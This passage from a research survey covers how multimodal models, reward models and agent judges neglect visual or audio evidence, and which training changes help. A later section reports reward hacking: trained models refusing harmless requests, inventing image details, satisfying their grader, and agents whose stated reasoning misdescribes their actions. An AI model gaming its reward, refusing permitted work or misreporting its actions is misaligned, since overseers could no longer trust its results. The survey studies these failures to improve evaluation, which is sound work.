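Researchers can also train a probe to predict which channel the model will follow. In the three-way conflicts between text, image and sound, Yan and colleagues found that this preference was barely detectable in the first 30% of layers. The signal rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through and weakened near the output. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe's accuracy went from about 50% to 90%, where chance is 33%. The larger models tended to show the preference earlier.

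Piao and colleagues found the signal in earlier layers. Most of their probes beat chance within two layers, and those for the same Qwen model came close to their final accuracy within the first few layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, the signal grew more gradually and peaked in the middle-to-late layers. The probe for whether Gemma would follow a real recording stayed near chance, but Gemma rarely did this, so the probe had few examples to train on.

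The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Yan and colleagues predicted a choice among three options, while Piao and colleagues asked open-ended questions and predicted separately whether the answer would follow each channel. An early probe may also detect the topic. If a model follows images more often for animals than for music, a probe that detects animals can predict the preference before the model has compared the channels.

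Yan and colleagues used their probe to detect hallucinations. On POPE, it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 94% of the time, averaged over three models. The probe could help developers flag suspect verdicts, but this result doesn't show that the preference caused the errors, because the model's answer may already be largely fixed at those layers.

A preference probe also doesn't show whether the content of the less preferred channel is still present in the model. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, several acoustic cues become harder to read out in the first 40% of layers, before the sharp rise that Yan and colleagues found. The model might therefore select between channels after weakening one of them, though the two studies used different sounds and tasks.

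### The missing experiment on judges

No published probes seem to test whether multimodal judges or reward models retain information from a channel they ignore. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) probes reward models for six dimensions of preference, not for channel use. *DiT-Reward* (2026) probes a frozen image generator and finds that human preferences are most readable at layer 24 (71.98%, up from 58.71% at layer 0), but this measure doesn't distinguish a picture's attractiveness from its fit to the prompt. *MJ1* (2026) argues, based on studies of general vision-language models, that judges lose access to visual evidence they have encoded.

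The evidence on judges comes from their behaviour. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, keep the transcript fixed, change the speaker's tone, and test separately whether a judge detects the change and whether it can identify which reply suits the tone. Judges with similar overall accuracy can fail for different reasons. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that, on their two larger datasets, the typical judge acts on only 54% of image edits whose subject it could read in the original picture. VisualPRM-8B, the one trained reward model they tested, missed about 25% of edits. A missed edit may have been undetected, or detected but overridden, so we can't tell from these figures whether the information was missing.

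A direct experiment would use pairs of captions that differ in one visual fact, such as the colour of a fence. Researchers could probe a reward model for the colour before and after preference training, then swap in activations from a picture with the other colour and check whether the scores reverse.

### What the four explanations predict

If biased preference data causes the neglect, the colour should stay readable but not affect the score, and better data should fix the score without a new encoder. The results for prolonged words and the adapter training fit this pattern. But these speech models were not trained on the kind of preference data used for reward models, so any bias must come from their general training, where the words alone are often enough to answer the question.

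Modality competition predicts that joint training leaves the losing channel poorly represented. Pitch information fades in the language model, which is consistent with this, but nobody has compared how well pitch can be read out there before and after joint training. The loss inside the encoder can occur without competition, since training on transcription does little to make a network preserve pitch.

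If the judging criteria cause a model to ignore information, the model should still have that information and report it when asked directly, as in the park bench example. The speech models failed when asked directly about pitch. A better rubric is unlikely to help a judge that can't give the right answer even when pitch is the only thing it has to assess.

Reasonable discounting predicts that models neglect the cues they read poorly, which fits Phi-4's handling of emotion. It may also explain the neglect of prolonged words. A probe can read that information from the last layer, but a model should weight a cue by how well the model itself can read it. The model's own answers about prolonged words are right only 37.1% of the time, so it may be right to give them little weight until further training improves its accuracy.

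## Which changes to training make a model use the neglected channel

You often can't tell which of the four explanations is right by observing a finished model, because a model that learned a text-only shortcut from its data may give the same verdicts as one in which text crowded out the image. Experiments that change one part of training and hold the rest fixed can better distinguish the explanations. Few of these experiments use evaluators, so much of the evidence comes from question-answering models and small classifiers.

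### Adding a caption that gives the answer away

*Same Reward, Different Skills* uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about pictures of labelled points in a coordinate plane. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The pictures come in pairs that share a question. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) in the first picture to (6, −1) in the second, so the model can't work out the answer from the question alone. Half of the reward is for a correct answer and half is for following the required format.

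The researchers trained three versions on the same 2,880 questions for 30 steps. The first version saw the real pictures and the second saw plain grey canvases. The third saw the real pictures plus a caption, written by another model that had not seen the question, which often contained enough detail to answer it. They then tested all three with pictures alone, on scenes more crowded than any in training:

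| Input during training | Accuracy on new scenes | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.748 | +0.323 |
| Picture and caption | 0.545 | +0.120 |
| Grey canvas | 0.395 | −0.030 |

On its own, the grey-canvas result has two possible explanations, because that version lacked both the pictures and nearly all of the reward for correct answers. The training method compares five answers to the same question, so it learns about correctness only when some are right and others wrong. If each answer is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

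$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5$$

Without the picture, the untrained model is right about 0.3% of the time, so only about 1.5% of the groups would contain both outcomes.

The caption version doesn't have this problem. By step 30 it answered 97–99% of its training questions correctly, about as many as the version trained on pictures alone. The two versions also had the same starting model, pictures, questions and reward, so the added text must have caused the loss of nearly two-thirds of the gain. The caption version scored at most 0.655 even when the researchers supplied captions for the test pictures, so the change of format at test time doesn't explain the loss.

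This is causal evidence for the data explanation, that the model learns less about using the picture when the text is enough to earn the reward. The effect appeared even though the captions weren't misleading. The picture was also readable, since the vision encoder stayed frozen and the first version learned to use the same visual input. However, the experiment doesn't rule out modality competition, because competition also depends on a useful cue in the text and could be how the caption slowed visual learning.

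The effect was partial, probably because the captions were incomplete. The caption alone was enough to answer 58% of these questions on scenes with eight points and 44.5% on scenes with twelve, and the rest still required the picture.

Training without pictures works surprisingly well on ordinary data. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on Geometry3K, a set of school geometry problems, with grey canvases in place of the pictures. When tested with real pictures, it achieved 52% of the improvement from training on real pictures, and a 7-billion-parameter model achieved 78%. The smaller model improved very little when the test pictures were missing too. A removal test can therefore show that a finished model uses its images, but not that it learned to do so from images.

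Developers may not need to replace all their data. When a third of the training questions came from the coordinate scenes and the rest from an ordinary collection, accuracy on crowded scenes rose by 0.275, compared with 0.330 when all of them came from coordinate scenes. With this mix, accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, slightly above the untrained model's 50.9%. Training only on coordinate scenes lowered it to 41.9%.

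### Changing the pairs or limiting the updates

Su and colleagues compared several remedies on an actual evaluator, a 2-billion-parameter reward model for generated images. They first tried to protect its visual abilities by limiting how much preference training could change it. Training small adapters or only the last four layers preserved slightly more of these abilities but made the model worse at predicting human preferences. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models gave lower visual accuracy than a straight line between the two models' accuracies would predict.

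Adding CrossPairs, the pairs with one image and two captions, to the training data worked better. It improved both visual accuracy and preference prediction. The new reward model also raised scores on GenEval, which tests whether generated images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, by an average of 4.0% when used to select images and 5.5% when used for reinforcement learning.

These results favour the data explanation, but CrossPairs come from visual reasoning datasets, so they teach visual skills as well as removing the bonus for attractive images. Also, limiting the updates does not rebalance them between channels, so we can infer little about modality competition from its failure. The gains from the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, which gives less weight to pairs solvable from text, are similarly ambiguous.

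The kind of visual error in the pairs matters too. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scoring layers on captions with a single altered fact. They trained one only on changes that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, could detect, and the other only on changes that CLIP missed. The two layers had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. They then retrained a scoring layer on a policy's own captions, labelled by automatic checks. Captions chosen with the retrained layer contained fewer invented objects, although the layer's benchmark score fell.

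### Rebalancing the gradients

If modality competition causes the neglect, slowing learning on the leading channel or speeding it up on the trailing one should help, even with the same data. Recent tests of this prediction use small classifiers.

Methods such as OGM-GE, which slows the leading channel, judge each channel's progress from the joint model's output. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, argue that the leading channel distorts this measure. They attach a linear probe to each channel's encoder and keep the probe's own training from affecting the encoder. If $P_m$ is the probe's accuracy for channel $m$, the method multiplies that encoder's gradient by

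$$s_m=\min\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{\max_j P_j-P_m}{\max_j P_j-\min_j P_j+\epsilon},\;2\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the boost, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the probes are 60% accurate for sound and 40% for video, and $\alpha=0.75$, the video gradient is multiplied by about 1.75 and the sound gradient stays the same. Because the formula divides by the gap, video would get almost the same boost if it trailed by only 1 percentage point. The method also smooths these quantities over time.

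Here are results on four of the eight datasets, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary joint training | OGM-GE | Probe-guided boost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotion) | 61.59 | 69.14 | 62.72 | 71.45 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | 79.05 | 77.25 | 79.17 | 77.33 |
| AVE (everyday events) | 86.54 | 86.96 | 87.41 | 87.23 |
| CMU-MOSI (sentiment) | 72.42 | 72.68 | 71.89 | 72.60 |

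The combination gained almost 10 points on CREMA-D, mostly because of OGM-GE, but lost 1.7 on Kinetics-Sounds. The AVE result depended on pretrained encoders. When the encoders started from random weights, the combination lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, while the boost alone still raised it by 0.4. Vo and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 clips were too few to train either encoder well, so slowing either one lowered accuracy.

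Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method of rescaling gradients can't tell an undertrained channel from an uninformative one, and that it would amplify a channel that contained only noise. A more important limitation for evaluators is that the gains came mainly with plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually train large language models with a variant of Adam. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying all of a channel's gradients by 1.75 changes the updates very little. Rescaling gradients alone may therefore do little for a reward model.

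Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, tested four published balancing methods on two datasets of people expressing opinions on video. None reliably beat simply joining the channels' features. With sound and video from CMU-MOSI, every method scored 1.2 to 7.6 points below this baseline. With text and video, the largest gain was 1.2 points. They used Adam for these comparisons, which may have weakened the methods that rescale gradients. Text alone is also nearly sufficient on such data, so there is little to gain from better balance. Xu and colleagues' more favourable comparison also covered other kinds of data.

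Their main objection is that how fast a model learns from a channel doesn't show how useful the channel is. To show this, they built a task with one fast channel and one slow one. OGM-GE strongly suppressed the fast channel whether or not its signal held up on new data. When the signal did hold up, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. When it didn't, accuracy stayed at 10.1%, so suppressing the fast channel didn't help even when it was the correct intervention. The model still reached 100% accuracy in training, which suggests that OGM-GE delayed learning the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Slowing a reward model's text pathway could fail in the same way.

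In another test, a hidden bit determined which channel carried the answer, and the model could work out this bit only by comparing the two channels. Gradient modulation reduced accuracy from 88% to 76%. This task resembles judging more than most benchmarks do, because an evaluator also has to compare its channels to tell whether an answer fits a picture.

### Training the slower channel first

Starting joint training with a better-prepared slow channel had a much larger effect. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained separate sound and video encoders on CREMA-D for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data, and then trained each combination jointly. These are the final accuracies:

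| Sound epochs before joint training | 1 video epoch | 50 video epochs | 100 video epochs | 200 video epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| 25 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

With 5 epochs of sound training, extending the video training from 1 epoch to 100 raised the joint model's accuracy by 21.2 points, though some of that gain may reflect the extra training alone. But after 200 epochs of video training, extending the sound training from 5 epochs to 25 lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Modality competition predicts this drop, because sound is the channel the model learns faster.

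The full method automates the schedule. It pauses whichever encoder has learned too far ahead of the other, and starts joint training shortly after the information available only from both channels together has peaked. It reached 83.5% on CREMA-D, compared with 59.5% for ordinary joint training, though it also used more training and an additional loss for each channel. Applying OGM-GE or two other balancing methods afterwards slightly reduced accuracy, apparently because the slower channel's good start had left little imbalance to correct.

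If this carries over to evaluators, a developer should first train a reward model to check images, and only then give it preference pairs that it can solve from the wording. *MSRL* uses roughly the opposite order, with text preferences first and images last. Training two reward models on the same data in opposite orders would be a good test of modality competition in an evaluator.

### Rewarding a model for describing each channel

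In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) studied question-answering models that take in both sound and images. When asked about a sound, these models often answer from the picture. To measure this, they took two real clips with different answers to the same question, combined each image with each recording, and computed a margin for every combination, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no".

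Suppose the question is whether there is a cello sound. An invented set of margins might look like this:

| | Cello recording | Trumpet recording |
|---|---|---|
| Cello image | 3 | 1 |
| Trumpet image | 1 | −1 |

Swapping the recording changes the margin by 2 on average, and so does swapping the image. With a cello on screen and a trumpet playing, the margin is still positive, so the model wrongly answers "yes". If $E_A$ is the average effect of the recording and $E_V$ that of the image, the Shortcut Index is

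$$\text{SI}=\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

The value is 0.5 here and should be 0 for a question about sound. Measured values ranged from 0.42 to 0.57 for two model families, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o-2.6.

Ma and Lin tried four ways of rewarding a model for using both channels, and none removed the shortcut. In each, a judge scored the model's description of what it saw and heard. In one version, the visual and audio scores had equal weight, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often. As a result, training increased the image's effect on the answers and left the recording's effect unchanged.

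The harm was small, as the index rose by only 0.019. The judge's scores may also have been partly fair, because the visual descriptions may have been better. In one of Ma and Lin's examples, the model left its audio description blank before training. Either way, equal weights in a reward formula don't guarantee equal influence, so developers need to check how often the evaluator awards each part. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a judge also strengthened the image's effect about twice as much as the recording's.

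Ma and Lin also considered rewarding a response only if swapping the recording would reverse the answer and swapping the image would not. None of the 716 responses checked met this condition. Once the model had written out its reasoning, its answer depended far more on that text than on the sound or image.

### Training on swapped clips

Their successful method trains directly on the swapped clips. The correct answer for each combination is the one that fits the recording when the question is about sound, and the one that fits the picture when the question is about the image. Every picture in a question about sound therefore appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the model can't use the picture to predict the label. Training raises the score of the correct answer until it exceeds the other answer's score by a set margin.

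On questions held back for the final test, the Shortcut Index fell 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. When the two channels disagreed, the share of answers that followed the recording rose by 13.7 percentage points. For questions about images, where the ideal index is 1, the index rose from 0.71 to 0.87, so the models did not simply switch their preference to sound.

A lighter version of the method, which trained adapters, reached an index of 0.21. The conflicts between channels mattered. When Ma and Lin blanked a channel instead of replacing it with a contradictory one, the index was about 0.40. Training on the original clips alone gave about a third of the improvement in the index and didn't make answers follow the recording more often. This supports the data explanation, because the same kind of training has a much larger effect once the irrelevant channel stops predicting the answer.

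How the model learns from the data may also matter. When Ma and Lin mixed swapped clips into reinforcement learning, the index fell by only 0.021. The amount of swapped data and the training schedule also differed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it suggests that good examples may do little if the reward is a weak way to learn from them. The repair did last through later reinforcement learning, with the index unchanged after 8,274 further steps.

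Nobody seems to have trained a judge this way. A version for written answers could pair each of two photographs with each of two answers, where each answer is correct for only one photograph, and label each pair by whether the answer fits the photograph.

### Connecting the image directly to the score

A different remedy is to give the score more direct access to the image. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with LLaVA-Reward, a reward model for generated images. They argue that visual information fades as it passes through a language model's layers. They therefore add a component that uses attention to connect the model's final internal state to the visual tokens as they were before entering the language model. A last layer turns the result into a score.

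They trained separate versions for three kinds of judgment. Accuracy with and without the link, counting ties as errors, was as follows:

| What the evaluator judges | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 39.7 | 55.2 |
| Visual defects | 87.3 | 91.1 |
| Match between picture and prompt | 68.2 | 66.1 |

The link improved judgments of safety and visual defects, which an evaluator can mostly make from the picture alone, but not judgments of how well the picture matches the prompt, which require both channels. The link may mainly strengthen cues already in the picture, since the visual tokens it retrieves have not yet interacted with the prompt. Reward models for image generators also tend to neglect the prompt rather than the picture, so better access to the picture does not address the channel they neglect. The link might do more for an evaluator of written answers, but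 Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

The choice of layer used to compute the score also matters. With a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, Li, Fan and colleagues gained 5.8 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench by attaching the scoring layer six layers below the top. They chose the layer using the same benchmark, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. Zhou and colleagues got their best results from the last layer, but they trained adapters throughout the language model, which may have allowed it to carry useful information to the top. A frozen model can't adjust, so a developer has to find the layer where the information is still easy to extract.

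### The interventions compared

All of these interventions change how a model learns except BIRCH, which has a judge correct the candidate answers before comparing them.

| Intervention | Tested on | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a caption that gives answers away | Question-answering model | Biased data | Gain falls from 0.323 to 0.120 at similar reward |
| Add CrossPairs | Reward model | Biased data | Visual accuracy and preference prediction both improve |
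| Give less weight to pairs solvable from text | Reward model | Biased data or modality competition | Accuracy on unfamiliar data rises from 68.1% to 78.5% |
| Train on swapped, relabelled clips | Question-answering model | Biased data | Shortcut Index falls from 0.559 to 0.224 |
| Slow the leading channel and boost the other | Small classifiers | Modality competition | From +9.9 to −4.6 points, depending on data and starting weights |
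| Train the slower channel longer before joint training | Small classifier | Modality competition | Accuracy rises from 60.1% to 81.3% |
| Slow a leading channel that is truly informative | Small classifier | Reasonable discounting | Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 97.4% |
| Reward descriptions of each channel | Question-answering model | Insufficient reward for using a channel | No clear reduction in the shortcut; one judge made it slightly worse |
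| Link visual tokens directly to the score | Reward model | Loss of visual information in later layers | Safety +15.5 points, match to the prompt −2.1 |
| Correct the candidate answers first (BIRCH) | Prompted judges | Judging criteria that favour rich text | Accuracy rises by 2.6 to 9.8 points |

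## Training and supervising agents that act on screens

A policy trained with a reward that checks the image poorly can raise its score while getting worse at its task. This is called reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists skipping the visual evidence as one form of it. Agents that operate computers by clicking and typing face the same risk, because developers use judges to decide which runs succeeded and then train on the verdicts.

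### What a weak check of the picture teaches

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in question answering. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. Each item had an image and a question, and the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward scores the structure of the response and strongly favours refusal.
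- The answer-aware reward also gives credit for keywords that match a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward adds credit for visual evidence and a penalty for hallucination. On these items, it checks the evidence by matching keywords.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the reference judge. The hacking rate is the share of responses that it classified as reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless request or inventing details of the image:

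| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but under the outcome-only reward, increasing model size beyond 8 billion parameters brought little further improvement. The 32-billion-parameter model still gave a worse response than its starting version on 54.9% of items.

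To find out whether training caused the failures, Yao and colleagues define the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[\,y_{\text{RL}}\text{ is hacking}\;\big|\;r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{start}})\,\big]$$

Here $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the response after reinforcement learning, $y_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's response to the same item, and $r$ is the training reward. Suppose the reference judge flags 40 of 100 responses, a hacking rate of 40%. If training raised the reward on 50 items and 30 of those responses were flagged, the NRFR is 60%. This is higher than the hacking rate, so the reward gains are concentrated on bad responses.

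The NRFR was higher than the hacking rate in several settings, and Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures. The NRFR formula doesn't quite show this, because it doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was already bad. The direct comparison with the starting model is better evidence.

Adding the keyword check to the answer-aware reward made hacking more common at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. A response can pass such a check by mentioning objects likely to be in the picture. On a separate set of chart questions, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check whether the evidence was really there, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence in a reward helps only if the check is reliable.

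That is plausible, but the task changed along with the check. The model that checked the evidence during training was also the reference judge, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy its grader. Each item also had only one image and one written response, so the experiment did not test agents that act on screens.

### The agent's own account

A judge of a screen agent has much more to read. It receives the user's instruction and a selection from the record of the run, which researchers call a trajectory. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines a trajectory as a repeating sequence of what the browser displayed, the agent's stated reason for its next action, and the action itself, ending with the final display. The judge can receive the screen as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, labels and fields. A judge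 given no screenshots may therefore still receive what was on the screen as text.

Together, the stated reasons form an account of the run, a text cue that is easy for an evaluator to rely on. The account is short and in order, describes each step in the task's terms, and is often right. But when an agent selects the wrong recipient, its account may name the intended one. Evaluators may also favor a detailed account because of informativeness bias, the preference for richer answers that Zou and colleagues found in judges.

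*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a case that fits this worry, in which a judge chose between two runs with the help of written narratives of each. In the first run, the agent verified a coding agent's changes and then finished. In the second, it failed to verify them, concluded that the coding agent had failed, and started doing the task by hand. The judge picked the second run. The paper attributes this error to the narratives sounding reasonable, but this is one case, and nobody reran it without the narratives.

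AgentRewardBench was the starting point for measuring how well judges evaluate agents' runs. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four web agents and had experts label each one a success or a failure. They tested 12 judges, mainly on precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so if a developer fine-tuned an agent on the runs the best judge accepted, about three in ten of those runs would be failures. Hand-written rules were more precise (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs.

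The paper also contains an early removal test. GPT-4o mini judged the runs with and without the final page, while the agent's actions and reasoning stayed in the prompt. The table gives precision, recall (the share of real successes that the judge accepted) and F1, which combines the two. The last column shows how many of the runs with repetitive loops the judge caught:

| Form of the final page | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loops caught |
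|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 62.1 | 81.7 | 70.6 | 16.8 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 46.4 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 70.8 | 18.5 |
| Neither | 60.7 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 59.1 |

The judge did respond to the page, even though F1 fell by only about 4 points without any view of it. Seeing the page made the judge's answers about loops much worse, apparently by distracting it from the action log, where loops are easiest to find. The test covers only the last page of each run and one fairly weak judge.

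Newer results on phone agents are more encouraging. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 runs and built a simple judge that receives the instruction, the actions and up to 48 small screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning. The judge was right on 90.9% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini. When it received only three full-size screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 1.6 points.

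These judges evidently don't need the agent's account, but we can't tell from this what they do when given an account that contradicts the screen. The quality of the judge seems to matter for training. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with different judges as the reward, the more accurate judges produced better agents.

### Long runs that look finished

Phone tasks are short compared with office work. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on recordings with a median of 121 steps. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when shown with its own instruction and as a failure when shown with the other instruction in the pair, though it still looks like a finished job. In one 115-step recording, the annotator makes a logo with a pentagon, but the swapped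 instruction asks for a triangle.

After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures. It pairs some recordings with swapped instructions, so a judge has to compare the instruction with the recording. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 98.9% of the recordings, both matched and swapped.

The table below compares two kinds of judge. A direct judge receives the whole recording in one request, with each screenshot shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels. For some models, four screenshots were merged into one image. A tool-using judge works like a coding agent and chooses which files and screenshots to open. The scores are for the 528 harder items and show balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures. A judge that always gives the same verdict therefore gets 50%. The last column is an average over the whole benchmark.

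| Judge | Direct | With tools | Images opened per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 | 1.0 |

The last column is unusual because it records neglect directly. A judge can't use a screenshot it never opened, and Gemma opened only one per recording, the minimum the prompt asked for. Opening few images isn't necessarily a mistake, since GPT-5.5 did much better with 12 images it chose than with small versions of all of them. Gemma also did poorly when it received everything, so opening too few images can't be its only problem.

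Lù and colleagues also ran a removal test. Given the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 57.7% and accepted 181 of 273 failures. Since this is barely better than guessing, the judges that score near 80% are almost certainly using the screenshots. However, people made these recordings, so the judges had no agent's account to rely on. AgentHorizon therefore measures whether judges can find the evidence in a long recording, but not whether they would still look for it if a ready-made summary were available.

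The judges had the most trouble recognising harmful side effects, where the recording shows the goal being achieved but also an action the user didn't ask for. GPT-5.5 identified 24.1% of these failures as side effects, and no other tool-using judge identified more than 12.1%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which a status update went to a company-wide Slack channel.

### Better evidence for the judge

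If a judge has trouble finding evidence in a long run, a developer can have a model write the evidence down first. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, do this for 220 tasks on English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed what an agent must have seen to justify its answer. The judge then works in three steps:

1. It goes through the screenshots and writes out the visible text, along with visual cues such as icons, badges and the contents of product photos. The agent's thoughts don't count as evidence unless the same information was on the screen.
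2. It splits the agent's final answer into claims, then matches each claim and each item on the human list to the extracted evidence.
3. It decides whether the evidence explicitly supports them.

An agent built on Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 87.1% of the English tasks. In 70.0% of the tasks it had also seen the required evidence, and in 55.7% that evidence supported every core claim in its answer. So more than a third of its apparent successes were not fully supported by what it had seen. In another run, an agent recommended a beginners' data course on Coursera after waiting on the landing page, without searching or opening the course page.

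An answer from memory fails the test even if it is correct, because the test is meant to check whether the agent verified it. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini runs that the judge had flagged for missing evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25 of them.

Nam and colleagues also tested the same judge model on the same runs, changing only the form of the input. The judge agreed with human labels on 89–97% of runs, depending on their length, when given extracted text, but on only 58–72% when given screenshots. BIRCH succeeded with a similar approach, turning what the image shows into written statements before the judge reaches a verdict.

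The comparison doesn't prove that the judge had been ignoring the screenshots. In the image conditions, the researchers either shrank the screenshots or fed them to the judge eight at a time, so it may have been unable to read or connect them. They also didn't test how much of the gain, if any, came from ruling out the agent's thoughts.

Extraction can also cause errors, because the later steps depend on what the extractor recorded. In one run, the agent correctly described a table's round top and slim legs from a product photo. The extracted text left those details out, so the judge rejected an answer that the photo supported. Agreement with people was 85.7% on tasks that depend on visual cues and 92.9–95.2% on the others.

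Some facts don't appear in any screenshot, such as whether a document has the right formatting on a page that the agent never displayed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, therefore let the judge inspect the environment itself. Their benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs, from web search, file systems and databases, and office software. For the office tasks, they replay the agent's actions on a separate machine, and the judge then examines the result with tools. These are F1 scores:

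| Judge | PowerPoint | Word | Excel | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, run record only | 45.1 | 48.4 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 76.3 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, run record only | 58.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | 83.1 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 77.3 |

Access to the environment added about 13 points overall for both models. A stronger judge can partly compensate for lacking that access, as Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini did with them.

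These gains came from giving the judges more information, and they don't show that the judges stopped neglecting screenshots. DeepSeek-V3.2, which takes only text, improved about as much as GPT-5 mini did. Shi and colleagues also varied the form in which the tools returned the screen. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, screenshots plus the accessibility tree for Excel, and for PowerPoint the tree alone did as well as both. With only 24 Word runs and 38 Excel runs, these differences are suggestive at most, but they give no reason to think that more channels are always better.

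### Deciding from one screenshot

A judge that receives every screenshot may still base its verdict on only one. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) document this behavior in models that answer questions about several images. They audited 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks and found that one image, or the question alone, was enough to answer 24.2% of them.

They then turned some or all of the images grey and computed how much of the images' benefit a single image recovers:

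$$\rho=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{one}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{text}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{text}}}$$

If accuracy is 40% with every image hidden, 55% with one visible and 60% with all of them, $\rho$ is 0.75. Across 23 open models, the median $\rho$ was 0.78 on the questions the audit had removed and 0.18 on those that need several images. When Cho and colleagues replaced the hidden images with unrelated images instead of grey ones, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14.

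On questions that need several images, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched an answer the same model gave when it could see only one image. Random wrong answers would have matched 46–53% of the time. The hardest 400 questions are difficult for current models too. Claude Opus 5.5 got the highest score on them, 67.9%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage the habit, because a correct answer from one image earns as much reward as one that combines several. Cho and colleagues change how the reward is divided among the tokens of a response. For each token, they compute

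$$\sigma=\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{all images})-\max_k\,\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{image }k)$$

A token with a probability of 0.8 given all the images and 0.2 given the best single image has a $\sigma$ of 1.39. If the best single image already gives it a probability of 0.78, $\sigma$ is 0.03. Tokens with a higher $\sigma$ get more of the credit for a correct answer and more of the blame for a wrong one. Weighting tokens this way raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than twice the gain from any of five other methods on the same data.

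These models weren't acting as judges, but trajectory benchmarks vary in the same way. On the phone tasks, judges that saw only the final screenshot were right on 80.5–85.5% of runs, and giving them up to 48 screenshots added 2.4 to 7.0 points. A judge trained on such runs could do well by learning to look only at the final screenshot. On AgentHorizon, judging from just the instruction and the final screenshot gave a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than chance. A judge that had learned to look only at the final screenshot would probably miss a message sent to the wrong channel halfway through a run.

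### Measured errors and inferred causes

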